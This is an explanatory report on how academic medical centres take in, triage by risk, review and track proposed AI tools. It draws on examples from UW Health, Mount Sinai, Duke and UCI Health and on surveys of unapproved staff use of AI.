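# How academic medical centres review, prioritise and track proposed AI tools

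## Why hospitals review AI tools themselves

An academic medical centre is a hospital, or a group of hospitals, joined to a medical school. Its staff treat patients, teach and do research. These centres now receive many proposals to use AI, such as a model that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), software that writes up a doctor's notes, or an assistant that answers patients' questions about appointments. Here, an AI tool is any predictive model, generative model or agent used in the hospital's work, whether the hospital bought it, built it or received it inside other software.

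Many centres have their own procedure for deciding which AI tools to allow and for tracking them afterwards. Parker, Economou and Silcox drew on a working group of six US health systems that had set up such procedures within the previous several years for *AI Governance in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University. They define AI governance as the practice of assessing individual tools so that a health system can use them safely, fairly, effectively and lawfully on its own patients. They found that this work took a lot of resources in every system they examined. Hospitals do it even though vendors test their products and the United States has a regulator for medical devices.

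### Four routes into the hospital

Part of the answer is that AI tools come in from several directions, and no single outside party sees them all.

Some AI tools reach a hospital through the company that sells it its electronic health record, the software staff use to keep charts, order drugs and write notes. Frank Meyers of the Federation of State Medical Boards told a committee of Wisconsin legislators in September 2026 that Epic Systems, a large record vendor, has built various AI applications into its product (WisBusiness, *AI’s role in healthcare expanding as tech develops*, 2026). Other vendors sell separate products. Meyers gave the example of Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which grew out of one of the first tools for recording and summarising patient visits.

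Hospitals also employ developers who build tools in-house, and researchers at an academic centre's medical school produce models that they want to see used. At UW Health, the health system affiliated with the University of Wisconsin's medical school, physician Brian Patterson's research team developed a model that identifies older adults at high risk of falling after an emergency department visit and refers them to preventive services (UW–Madison Department of Emergency Medicine, *UW Health names Brian Patterson to new clinical AI leadership role*).

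How an AI tool enters a hospital determines who there hears about it. A new purchase normally passes through the procurement office, and an in-house model needs help from the IT department, but an AI function that a vendor adds to software already in use may pass through neither.

### Predictive models, generative models and agents

A predictive model estimates how likely an outcome is. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* gives readmission, the onset of disease and falls as typical examples. UW Health uses a model called SMART-AI to flag hospitalised patients who may have an opioid use disorder, based on their health records. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a review of the field, describes a before-and-after study of the model in more than 51,000 hospitalised adults. Screening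 with the model did about as well as clinicians alone at getting patients a specialist consultation. Patients in the AI period also had 47% lower odds of readmission within 30 days, but this was a secondary outcome, and the study did not fully control for other changes over the same years.

Generative models produce new text, images or sound. The usual hospital example is the ambient scribe, which records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note. UW Health ran a randomised trial of such a tool with 66 clinicians between August 2024 and March 2025, according to WisBusiness' *UW Health study shows benefits of AI scribe tool in health care*. A generative model's errors are harder to count than a predictive model's because they appear in fluent prose. Meyers told the Wisconsin legislators that a scribe had recorded a patient as having taken psychedelic mushrooms, although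 nobody had mentioned them during the visit. The error went into the patient's record, and her primary care doctor later received a letter that listed the supposed drug use as a possible cause of her symptoms.

An agent goes further and carries out steps in the hospital's systems, such as changing a chart or authorising an order. Hanus and Rude (2026) report in *Overview of AI Use in Wisconsin Hospitals and Policy Considerations* that Utah has used a state waiver to let a health care institution's AI agent authorise routine prescription refills without a clinician's approval. Writing for the Wisconsin Hospital Association, they knew of no member hospital that let AI act so independently in diagnosis or treatment. However, the line between a scribe and an agent is already blurred. According to Meyers, scribes that once only wrote summaries now enter information into the record and prepare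 prescription renewals for a clinician to sign.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this intermediate kind, Hyperscribe, in unusual detail. Hyperscribe transcribes a visit, identifies who is speaking, detects what the clinician wants done and turns that into structured chart entries. Several of the paper's authors work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, so this is largely a vendor's account of its own product, but it includes the product's faults. In one case, a patient described her father's psychiatric problems and the software recorded them as hers.

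The company also scored seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, using criteria that clinicians had written for each case. The median score stayed between 83% and 84% for the first four versions, in which the engineers reworked prompts and data formats. It rose to about 95% with the fifth, when they moved to newer underlying language models. This improvement is also a warning for hospitals, because a tool's behaviour can change a great deal after a change that the hospital did not make and might not hear about.

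### What the device regulator covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. Much hospital software does not. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency now reads that exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces it to four criteria, and software has to meet all of them to stay outside:

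- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or a monitoring instrument.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's chart or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

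According to *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, software that offers options and shows its reasoning is probably outside device regulation, while software that interprets images, gives time-critical directives or does not show its reasoning is likely to face oversight. On that reading, a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays is a device, and an alarm that tells a nurse to treat for sepsis at once probably is too. A list of patients at risk of falls, with the reasons shown, probably is not. Under the January 2026 guidance, the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reported.

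Documentation and administrative tools mostly receive even less federal oversight. The FDA has previously signalled that it regards some functions that help with clinical documentation as administrative support, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), though it remains unclear how the agency views the full range of these products. According to Joyce, Economou and Silcox's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), many administrative and documentation tools fall outside federal regulation entirely. Yet a wrong diagnosis in an AI-written note can mislead the next doctor as badly as a wrong alert can.

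The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), but MedTech Dive reported that most AI devices are in radiology. Meanwhile, nearly a third of US hospitals have put generative AI into their health records, according to a figure that Shah and colleagues cite. The rules for generative AI that does count as a device are unsettled. In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking how it should assess such products before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

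Even a tool that the FDA has cleared may do poorly in a particular hospital. The agency judges the manufacturer's evidence for a stated use. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Nobody in that process tests the tool on the buying hospital's patients. In *Responsible Use of AI to Support Patient Care*, a presentation to Wisconsin legislators, UW Health executive Liao reported a national roundtable's view that testing on a generic pool of patients has limits because health care organisations serve different populations.

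Even if an alarm's error rates for patients with and without a condition stay the same, a smaller share of its alarms will be right in a hospital where the condition is rarer. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of the patients who have a condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the condition, it flags 80 of them correctly and 90 others by mistake, so nearly half its alarms are right. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 have it, the same alarm flags 16 correctly and 98 by mistake, so about one alarm in seven is right. Nurses in the second hospital may well learn to ignore it. Differences in how staff record data, or in what they do once an alarm sounds, can widen the gap between hospitals.

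In October 2026, provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Makers know how they built and trained their models, which hospitals often do not. This supports more testing by makers, but it does much less to justify ending hospital reviews, because makers still lack each hospital's patients, data and ways of working. Liability is another reason for hospitals to review tools themselves. Parker and colleagues quote Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, warning that health systems would end up "holding the bag on liability" when algorithms go wrong.

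### How UW Health came to have a front door

These reasons don't explain why the review should be central, since a hospital could let each department examine its own tools. UW Health began with something close to that. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022), written by staff of the health system and its university, describes the history.

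When UW Health put its first predictive models into use, it formed a separate workgroup for each one. A group might include doctors, nurses, data scientists, IT staff and a bioethicist. Its members tested the model on past and current UW Health patients, overall and by demographic group. They reviewed its input variables, assessed whether its output suited the clinical setting, and kept measuring its performance and use after launch. Senior leaders approved each project individually, usually through an executive who sponsored it.

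The workgroups were good at this because they were small and quick and brought in the expertise each tool needed. But no one could see all the models at once or make sure that one group's standards matched another's. So the health system created a single Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee as a "front door" for every clinical model and kept the workgroups as sub-committees.

The committee defines terms, sets principles and hears each proposal first. If a proposal looks worth pursuing, the committee commissions a sub-committee to evaluate that application in detail and report back. Under one of the principles, evaluators must test every predictive model, whether bought or built in-house, on UW Health's own data. The committee covers tools that affect clinical care, including forecasts of bed capacity, but not purely financial models. It also does not necessarily oversee AI in an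 FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is already well characterised. This exemption is somewhat at odds with the principle of local testing, but it lets the committee concentrate on tools that no outside body has reviewed.

By August 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment, across nine applications. There were more deployments than applications, presumably because the hospital counted replacing a model with a better version as a new deployment. The hospital uses "retirement" to mean withdrawing a tool that worked but is no longer needed. One retired model predicted which days an emergency department would be crowded, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its regular staffing and no longer had a call-in shift. The non-deployment was a tool that performed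 too poorly in testing to go live.

These figures are no longer current, and they measure activity, not benefit to patients. The people who compiled them also helped to run the process. Still, one tool was not deployed, which shows that the process could stop a tool. Liao and colleagues acknowledged that the committee might not know of AI embedded in a broader product that the vendor did not market as an algorithm.

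They add that they probably could not have justified the committee before the hospital had several models that needed oversight. The hospital formed it only once there were too many tools for anyone to keep track of, which seems the most useful part of the history for another centre. Hospitals elsewhere also faced outside pressure to oversee their tools. In 2022 California's attorney general began writing to hospital chief executives to ask for a list of the commercial decision-making tools they used, and Parker and colleagues say the request showed the need for a central inventory.

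Later accounts from UW Health describe new posts and new kinds of tool but give no updated totals. Patterson became its first physician director of clinical AI in June 2024, by which time a pilot had helped staff draft more than 5,000 messages to patients. By November 2026, UW Health was using a second AI system to screen AI-written chart summaries against a nine-item scorecard before releasing them to clinicians, according to WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026). In tests on real patient records, the best version of this system agreed with physician reviewers about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another, and took seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. The hospital's 2022 principles were written for predictive models and refer to sensitivity and alarm rates, which are of little help in judging written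 text.

Other centres have also adopted the "front door". Dyrda (2026) reported in *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product* that UChicago Medicine uses the same name for its intake process, in which staff sort every submission by risk before evaluation begins.

Hospitals with a formal entry point for AI proposals take them through roughly the same sequence of steps. Someone submits a proposal in a standard form (intake), and staff sort it by risk to decide how closely to examine it (triage). The hospital chooses which proposals to pursue first (prioritisation), and a committee weighs the evidence and decides or advises (review). Staff then enter the tool in a central record (registration), follow its performance and safety in use (tracking), and eventually withdraw it (retirement). Tools often repeat some of these steps, for instance when a committee asks for a pilot and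 then reviews the tool again with the results.

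## Deciding what must be submitted and taking proposals in

A hospital with an intake process for AI tools has to tell staff which tools must go through it. Academic centres do this through scope rules, which vary widely in the software and the kinds of work they cover.

### Broad and narrow scope rules

Duke Health, in North Carolina, requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care with an internal oversight programme, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The requirement covers models that learn from data, rules that clinicians wrote from experience or published research, and software that follows an accepted clinical guideline. For example, if kidney specialists write a ten-line rule to flag patients whose drug dose may be too high, they have to register it just as they would a neural network.

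There is a good case for this requirement, because a nurse who sees an alert usually can't tell whether it came from machine learning or from a threshold that some doctors agreed on, and a badly chosen threshold can harm a patient too. The hospital also avoids arguments about what counts as AI. The drawback is the volume of work, since somebody has to register each small rule and keep its entry up to date. As worded, Duke's requirement covers only patient care, so it would not apply to software that ranks job applicants.

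Mount Sinai Health System, in New York, instead defines its scope by technology. Its *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) covers anything with an AI component that employees, students, contractors or vendors use in the health system's work, even on their own phones. This includes hiring, billing and teaching tools. Nebraska Medicine/UNMC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* is similarly broad and applies to the design, development, deployment and use of AI across the enterprise.

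Other centres should avoid copying Mount Sinai's definition of an AI tool, which is software that uses AI or other advanced algorithms and "can independently change its own analytical methods". Read literally, this excludes most predictive models in hospitals, because developers typically train them once and then freeze them. The same policy also covers robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed clerical steps and often learns nothing, so Mount Sinai evidently intends a broad reading. But a department that wanted to avoid review could cite the literal definition.

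UW Health's rule is narrower and exempts purely financial models and some FDA-approved devices. Liao and colleagues give the example of software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Both exemptions carry risks. A model that predicts whether a patient will pay can affect care indirectly, for instance if a clinic starts using it to decide whom to call about an open appointment. A retinal program that did well in the manufacturer's study may do worse with a different camera. Liao and colleagues say that non-clinical projects at UW Health have adopted similar principles, especially local testing, but these projects remain outside the committee's remit.

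The table shows how the three rules would treat the same five tools, going by their wording.

| Tool | Duke | Mount Sinai | UW Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing rule written by clinicians, without machine learning | In scope | Probably not | Probably not |
| FDA-approved software that reads retinal photographs | In scope | In scope | Not necessarily |
| Forecast of how many beds the hospital will need | Probably | In scope | In scope |
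| Model that predicts whether a patient will pay | Out | In scope | Out |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Out | In scope | Out |

A hospital can review some tools in scope more thoroughly than others. Parker and colleagues found that some health systems reviewed only machine-learning tools, and others only tools for the whole enterprise. In another arrangement they describe, billing and business tools need only registration, while tools that directly affect care get a more thorough review. This last arrangement seems best, because a short registration takes little time and a hospital can't judge how much scrutiny a tool needs until it knows the tool exists.

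### Where research ends and hospital review begins

Many proposals at an academic centre start as research, which is reviewed by an ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board. Its members weigh the risks to study participants and decide whether researchers must obtain their consent. They don't normally decide whether a hospital should run a tool for years, or who will fix it when it breaks.

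At UW Health, the AI committee oversees tools that the health system introduces to improve care, while the ethics board and research leaders oversee tools used in research. The committee also hears about research projects that need IT work, and it checks with the ethics board that every application falls under one process or the other. Mount Sinai sends research uses to its office for protecting human subjects and clinical uses to a separate AI Review Board. The human-subjects office also decides whether patients must consent to an AI tool used in their ordinary care.

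Some projects go to neither. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes how staff at Boston Children's Hospital used an internal chatbot called InternalGPT. (HIPAA is the US law on the privacy of health information.) It reports that the ethics board did not evaluate the project because the study team judged it to be quality improvement and not research on human subjects, which federal regulations and the hospital's guidelines allow. But hospitals introduce a lot of AI as quality improvement, so a centre that relies on its ethics board to notice new tools will miss many of them.

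Centres also need to define the point at which a research model requires approval for use in care. Suppose an ethics board lets a researcher test a model on past records, and the results look good. Nobody has yet approved letting nurses act on the model's output. Mount Sinai approves each intended use separately, with its own evaluation, even if the software is the same. A workable trigger for other centres would be the first time a model's output reaches someone who is treating patients outside the study.

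### Mount Sinai's procedure step by step

Mount Sinai invites every team member to submit ideas through an AI Idea Intake Form in ServiceNow, a system for handling workplace requests. Each proposal needs a sponsor. Under the policy, the sponsor should be able to explain in simple written terms what the model does, how it works and what benefit to expect. The sponsor should also keep benchmarks or tests that would show whether the model is working as intended. Reviewers also need to know the tool's intended use, how it limits bias, and whether it handles sensitive information, which covers patient and student records, personal details and confidential business data.

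A tool's intended use determines who decides on it. The AI Review Board decides on clinical and operational tools used in patient care, and on billing and coding tools. Tools for employment decisions, such as hiring or promotion, go to an AI Executive Committee, which consults the health system's lawyers. Teaching and research tools go to the medical school's IT leaders. If more than 200 people at the school are likely to use one, a committee on teaching and discovery helps evaluate it. Department heads decide on all other tools.

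A clinical proposal then goes through these steps:

1. Staff check the submission for duplicates and gaps.
2. The sponsor presents it to the AI Review Board, which meets twice a month. Vendors may not attend.
3. The board votes on whether to allow a proof of concept, a limited trial of the idea.
4. The sponsor comes back with the results.
5. The board votes again, this time on deployment.

The check at the start stops two departments from buying separate products for the same job, but it only works if the hospital has a good list of what it already owns. Keeping vendors out of the meeting means someone at the hospital has to understand the tool well enough to answer questions about it. This is a useful test because the same person may later have to explain the tool to colleagues.

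With two votes, a board can test a tool before deciding whether to rely on it. At the first vote, the board has little beyond the sponsor's case and the vendor's figures. By the second, it has results from Mount Sinai. But the trial also makes the tool harder to reject, because clinicians who have used it for several months will not want to give it up, and the vendor may have offered the trial cheaply for that reason. A board can protect itself by setting the trial's end date and measure of success at the first vote.

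Holding two votes on each tool also takes up meeting time. Suppose the board can deal with five items at a meeting, or 120 over 24 meetings a year. Each tool that goes live takes up two of those items, so the board could bring at most 60 tools into use a year, even if it turned nothing down.

After approval, a department leader runs the tool's introduction. Staff review the contract, using an AI checklist where one applies, and tell the compliance department about the tool. If it uses identifiable patient data, they also tell the privacy officer. The IT department, Digital and Technology Partners, lists the tool and its approved scope of use. A material change to the tool or its use should trigger a re-evaluation, and the policy also sets a schedule of reviews after deployment.

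Employees may use a publicly available AI tool for a job task if their supervisor agrees and they enter no sensitive information. This is sensible, since the board need not review minor uses such as editing an email with a chatbot. But the exception weakens the process for borderline tools. The policy also requires sponsors to present any AI tool to a committee before its use, and it does not clearly separate tools that need a committee from those that need only a supervisor. Supervisors' approvals are probably not recorded on the central list either.

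### Forms in two stages

The person who has the idea for a tool often can't answer technical questions about it. A ward nurse, for example, can describe the problem, the patients it affects and what staff do now, but probably can't say how well a model's predicted risks match actual outcomes or whether it performs equally well for men and women.

UW Health therefore split its form into two parts. It added questions about AI to the template it already used for improvement projects. The requester answers the basic questions before the committee discusses the proposal. If the committee wants to proceed, a sub-committee of experts completes the rest, and the committee approves no model until the form is complete. The form also includes steps for checking for unfairness and other ethical problems, so the people who test the model's accuracy deal with these at the same time.

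Splitting the form saves expert time because experts complete the technical part only for proposals the committee takes up. Suppose a hospital receives 60 proposals a year and the technical part takes experts 20 hours per proposal. Completing it for all 60 would take 1,200 hours, but if the committee takes up only 15, the experts would need 300. A short opening form also gives busy staff less reason to avoid intake.

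On the other hand, the committee bases its first decision on information from someone who wants the tool. Requesters may overstate the problem or not know that an existing tool addresses it. The sub-committee should also recheck the basic answers, even though the committee has already seen them.

### How tools miss intake

Even a well-designed form only captures the tools that someone submits. People skip intake because they have never heard of it, don't think of their software as AI, or expect the process to be slow. Parker and colleagues found that health systems ran information campaigns, talked directly to staff involved in purchasing and trained in-house developers to contact the governance team. Some also arranged for other offices, mostly IT and procurement, to catch tools that hadn't been submitted. Parker and colleagues add that some tools are still missed.

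Purchasing is the obvious place to check AI proposals, because vendors usually want a signed contract. At UCI Health, an academic centre in California, every AI proposal goes through a procurement review before it reaches the AI committee, according to *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?* in Becker's Hospital Review. The vendor fills in a long questionnaire on data privacy, algorithm transparency and possible bias, and data scientists, AI researchers and IT staff review the answers.

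Vendor questionnaires are limited because vendors write the answers. UCI Health reduces this problem by having people with technical knowledge read them. Commercial developers told Parker and colleagues that health systems often ask too few questions about their products. Purchasing checks also miss tools that are free.

IT security staff can catch some free tools and some that departments buy on small budgets, because most software that uses patient records needs a login or a data connection. Ethics boards can refer studies that involve AI to the AI team, as they do at UW Health. Each office needs only to add one question to its existing form ("Does this product include AI?") and hold the request until the AI team has seen it. A hospital that asks the question without holding the request will learn about tools after they have gone live.

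Hospitals need to search separately for tools that were in use before their intake process existed. Some health systems that Parker and colleagues spoke to were registering such tools retrospectively, or considering it. UW Health has a shortened procedure for bringing older applications under its current standards. A shorter review makes sense because the hospital already has experience with the tool, but reviewers could mistake years of use for proof that it works, when perhaps nobody ever measured whether it does.

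### AI features inside existing products

Checks on purchases and new connections rarely catch embedded features, the AI functions that arrive inside software the hospital already has. For example, an update to the health record might add a button that drafts replies to patients. The update would need no new contract or login, and the data would go to a company the hospital already trusts.

The IT department at Columbia University's medical centre warns staff in *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC* that vendors often add capabilities through updates, and that a new feature may become available to staff before the department has finished its security review. It also acknowledges that no technical control can fully prevent accidental disclosure of sensitive information as new features appear.

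Health systems told Parker and colleagues that developers often had a different idea of what counted as a "substantial change". Many of these disagreements concerned privacy and data security, but some arose when a vendor added AI to a product that had none. A rule like Mount Sinai's, which requires a new evaluation for material changes, only works if someone tells the hospital about them.

Hospitals can address this problem mostly through the contract and the people who manage each product. A contract could list the changes the vendor must report, such as any new AI function, a replacement of the underlying model or a new use of patient data, and could require the vendor to deliver new AI functions switched off. Someone at the hospital then has to read each update's release notes and open an intake request for anything on the list. Large vendors may refuse such terms, especially to a single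 hospital, but the hospital can still assign someone to read the notes.

UCI Health makes an internal "second pass" over algorithms embedded in its record system to check their safety and transparency, even though it already knows the system's vendor.

### Unapproved use by staff

Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, may involve no contract or update, as when a doctor types a question into a chatbot on a phone. Several organisations have tried to measure how often this happens, but most of them sell products or services to hospitals.

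The clearest figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI*, which reports a December 2025 online survey of 518 US health professionals (256 care providers and 262 administrators). CITE Research ran the survey for Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI tools for clinicians and so benefits if hospitals worry about free ones. 17% of respondents said they had used an unauthorised AI tool at work, and another 40% had come across one without using it, which together make up the headline figure of 57%. About half of those who had used one wanted to work faster, and a third said that the hospital had no approved tool or that the approved one lacked what they needed.

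Wolters Kluwer's conclusion that clinicians are more likely to experiment with unapproved tools rests on the answers of only about ten providers and five administrators. These are the people who gave curiosity as a reason for using such tools, and they make up 26% of the providers who had used one and 10% of the administrators. More administrators (19%) than providers (15%) said they had used unapproved tools.

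The figure for patient care is harder to interpret. Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced that one in ten had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* took this to mean one in ten of all respondents, which would be about 52 people, well over half of those who had used an unapproved tool. If it means one in ten of those users, the number is about nine. Hospitals would respond quite differently to these two results.

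Black Book Market Research found much more use in a survey of 92 leaders and 136 front-line staff, published the same month and summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*. Of the front-line staff, 58% had used a generic AI tool such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini for work in the past month, and 39% used one at least weekly. Among those who used shadow AI, 17% said they sometimes or often included identifiable patient data, and another 27% said they rarely did but that it might slip in. Of the leaders, 54% were at least somewhat confident that staff mostly used AI through approved channels.

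The two surveys measured different things. Wolters Kluwer asked people to admit to breaking a rule, so its 17% is probably too low. Black Book counted generic tools, and some hospitals have approved versions of these, so its 58% probably overstates unapproved use. The answers about patient data may matter most to a privacy officer, but if the users were the 58% of front-line staff, the 17% is about 13 people.

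TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (September 2026) reported on a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders in charge of identity security or AI strategy. Vanson Bourne ran the survey for Imprivata, which sells software for controlling access to systems. Of the respondents, 72% said their organisation at least occasionally put AI tools into use without formal IT approval. The survey figure does not measure the share of staff involved. TechTarget describes the tools as AI agents, but only 28% of respondents had deployed agents and 44% were piloting them. Respondents were probably thinking of AI more broadly, unless practically every organisation with agents had let some in without approval.

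In the Imprivata survey, about 73% of respondents whose organisation had a chief AI officer said that staff could deploy agents without IT approval, compared with 54% of those whose organisation had a chief information officer. This suggests that appointing a chief AI officer is not enough to ensure that IT approves agents before staff deploy them. It does not show that the post makes matters worse, because organisations with more AI may be more likely to appoint a chief AI officer.

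Other surveys measure use without asking about approval. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, and over 80% used AI professionally. *Use of large language models by academic hospitalists* covers doctors who look after inpatients at eight academic institutions, and 170 respondents (67.1%) had used a language model in clinical practice. Of these, 88.9% had used OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions and is free to verified US clinicians, and 58.5% had used ChatGPT. Some of their hospitals may have approved these tools, but a free product doesn't have to go through purchasing, even if most of a hospital's doctors use it for clinical questions.

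People use such tools because they find them useful. Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed written answers from a survey of 357 physicians in Sweden, where European device rules do not authorise general chatbots for clinical use. Physicians described using them for second opinions on rare cases, for letters and documentation, and to keep up with research, making up for gaps in the systems their employers provided. The answers date from December 2023 and January 2024, so they are little guide to how many physicians use chatbots now, but the later American surveys found much the same motives. Petersson and Holmén conclude that hospitals should not rely on prohibition alone.

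An incident in Ontario shows how a ban on unapproved tools can fail. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes a September 2024 video meeting where hospital doctors discussed seven liver patients. Otter.ai, an unapproved transcription tool, joined the meeting and recorded it. The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. The invitation was still in his personal calendar because he had used a private email address and the organiser had never removed him. Staff found out only when Otter.ai emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to people on the invitation. The hospital then had to contact 65 of them.

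The hospital responded by blocking AI scribes on its network, revising its policies and adding AI to its privacy training. The block would not have prevented this incident, because the physician had installed the software on his own device and no longer worked at the hospital. Two of the commissioner's further recommendations fit the case better, namely that hosts admit each participant to a meeting by hand and that the hospital check that it removes people's access, including calendar invitations, when they leave.

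Network logs have the same limitation. They record which outside addresses the hospital's computers contact, so IT staff can count visits to known chatbots and see which departments make the most. This is a good way to find unmet needs. But the logs usually don't show what people typed, and they don't record any activity on phones using mobile data.

An approved chatbot gives people an alternative to public ones, and its logs are much more informative. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* examined 30,503 conversations over 11 months in a secure tool that one centre had provided. More than half concerned emails and documents. However, 5.9%, or about 1,800, involved clinical decisions, which the tool was not intended for, although nearly all its users were non-clinicians. The hospital would have had no record of these conversations if staff had used a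 public chatbot.

Providing an AI tool does not mean that all staff will use it. At Boston Children's, 2,149 people, or 13.6% of employees, obtained access to InternalGPT in its first 14 months. Black Book found that front-line staff at organisations with mature AI governance were 30% less likely to use shadow AI every week. Such organisations may differ in other ways, and a 30% reduction from 39% would still leave more than a quarter of staff using shadow AI weekly.

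Staff at academic centres may be unsure which rules apply, because many also belong to a university. At Columbia, the medical centre may reach a different decision from the wider university about using a tool with sensitive data, so a professor who follows the university's list in good faith could break the hospital's rules. A single page showing which tools staff may use with which data would probably prevent more of these mistakes than another warning. Penalties can work against the hospital, because staff who fear dismissal, which Mount Sinai's policy allows, are unlikely to tell anyone which tools they have been using.

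### Applications that staff build

Liao and colleagues were confident in 2022 that UW Health's committee knew about custom-built tools, because the tools' developers needed so much help from the informatics and IT departments. That assumption is less reliable now. In *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026), a product leader at the software company Oracle describes how AI could help someone build an application in a day. A clinic manager who once had to ask IT for a referral tracker can now make one alone, and may not think of it as an AI project.

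Josephson's article is a column about a conference panel whose speakers came from technology companies, so it offers advice rather than results from hospitals. Judy Molenaar, head of information security at the prescription network Surescripts, recommended telling employees which models they may use, for which purposes and in which computing environments. Such specific guidance is more useful to someone about to start building than a general instruction to use AI responsibly.

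The best time to check these applications is before they get access to real data. People can experiment freely with invented patients in a separate environment, and the hospital learns about the project when they ask to connect it to the health record. An employee can still copy patient details into an application by hand, so staff also need training on the rule.

The hospital also has to decide when an experiment becomes a tool that must be submitted. Josephson warns of improvised solutions that turn into "an informal dependency". A spreadsheet helper that one person uses and checks probably doesn't need to be submitted. Once colleagues rely on it, or it starts to change records or influence care, somebody should submit it. The person who built it may have moved to another job by then, so the form should name someone who will keep it working.

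## Sorting proposals by risk

At triage, staff place each proposal in a risk tier, which determines what evidence and approvals it needs. This leaves reviewers more time for the tools that could do the most harm. But staff choose the tier before anyone at the hospital has tested the tool, so their choice is partly a guess.

### What makes a tool risky

Risk managers usually define risk as the severity of a harm combined with the probability that it occurs. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, starts from the same definition in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). Software seldom injures anyone physically and mostly does harm through wrong, late or missing information. IMDRF therefore also counts a loss of effectiveness as harm, for instance when a tool brings bias into a decision.

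Staff triaging a proposal don't know how likely the tool is to cause harm, so they have to judge this from what they can find out about it. They can ask how directly its output affects care. Software that controls an insulin pump acts on the patient directly, whereas a doctor weighs a risk score in a chart against what else she knows about the patient. Staff can also ask at what stage of care the tool is used. A later test may reveal an error in early screening, but there are few chances to catch an error in a treatment plan before the patient is treated.

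A user may be able to check a tool's output if they have the skill, the underlying information and enough time. IMDRF separates software whose logic users can follow, such as a decision tree, from software that provides only a partial explanation or none. A nurse with only thirty seconds to check an output won't have time to use even a good explanation.

IMDRF describes four degrees of autonomy:

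- **Non-autonomous:** a person considers the output when making a decision.
- **Supervised:** the output affects care without anyone approving it, but a person watches and can step in.
- **Conditionally autonomous:** the software acts alone in some cases, for example by clearing normal results and sending abnormal ones to a clinician.
- **Autonomous:** the output affects care without any user stepping in.

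Risk also depends on whether an error can be reversed, since a clinician can correct a draft letter before it goes out but can't take back a dose once it's given. Some errors, such as the scribe's false report of psychedelic mushrooms, become harder to undo as they spread.

Less severe harm to many patients can matter more than severe harm to a few. Suppose a scheduling tool handles 200,000 appointments a year and causes a harmful delay in one of every 1,000, or 200 in total. A sepsis alarm used for 10,000 inpatients that seriously harms patients at the same rate would harm 10. The alarm's errors are worse, but a hospital that looks only at severity could overlook the scheduling tool. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, developers and other groups, includes a separate evaluation of population impact in its *Responsible AI Checkpoint 1* (2024).

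The last two usual criteria are data sensitivity and whether the tool is regulated as a medical device. A tool that sends identifiable records to an outside company can compromise patients' privacy even if its output is perfect. Device status determines which legal duties apply, but it is a poor substitute for judging harm because many documentation tools fall outside FDA regulation.

CHAI (2026) has released a third version of its Risk Categorization Tool, which rates a proposal as low, medium or high on 19 "risk modifiers" covering patient safety, technology and data. Heldenberg (2026), who runs a company that sells AI interpreting to hospitals, explains that the tool gives no overall score and that a single high rating should prompt a deeper review.

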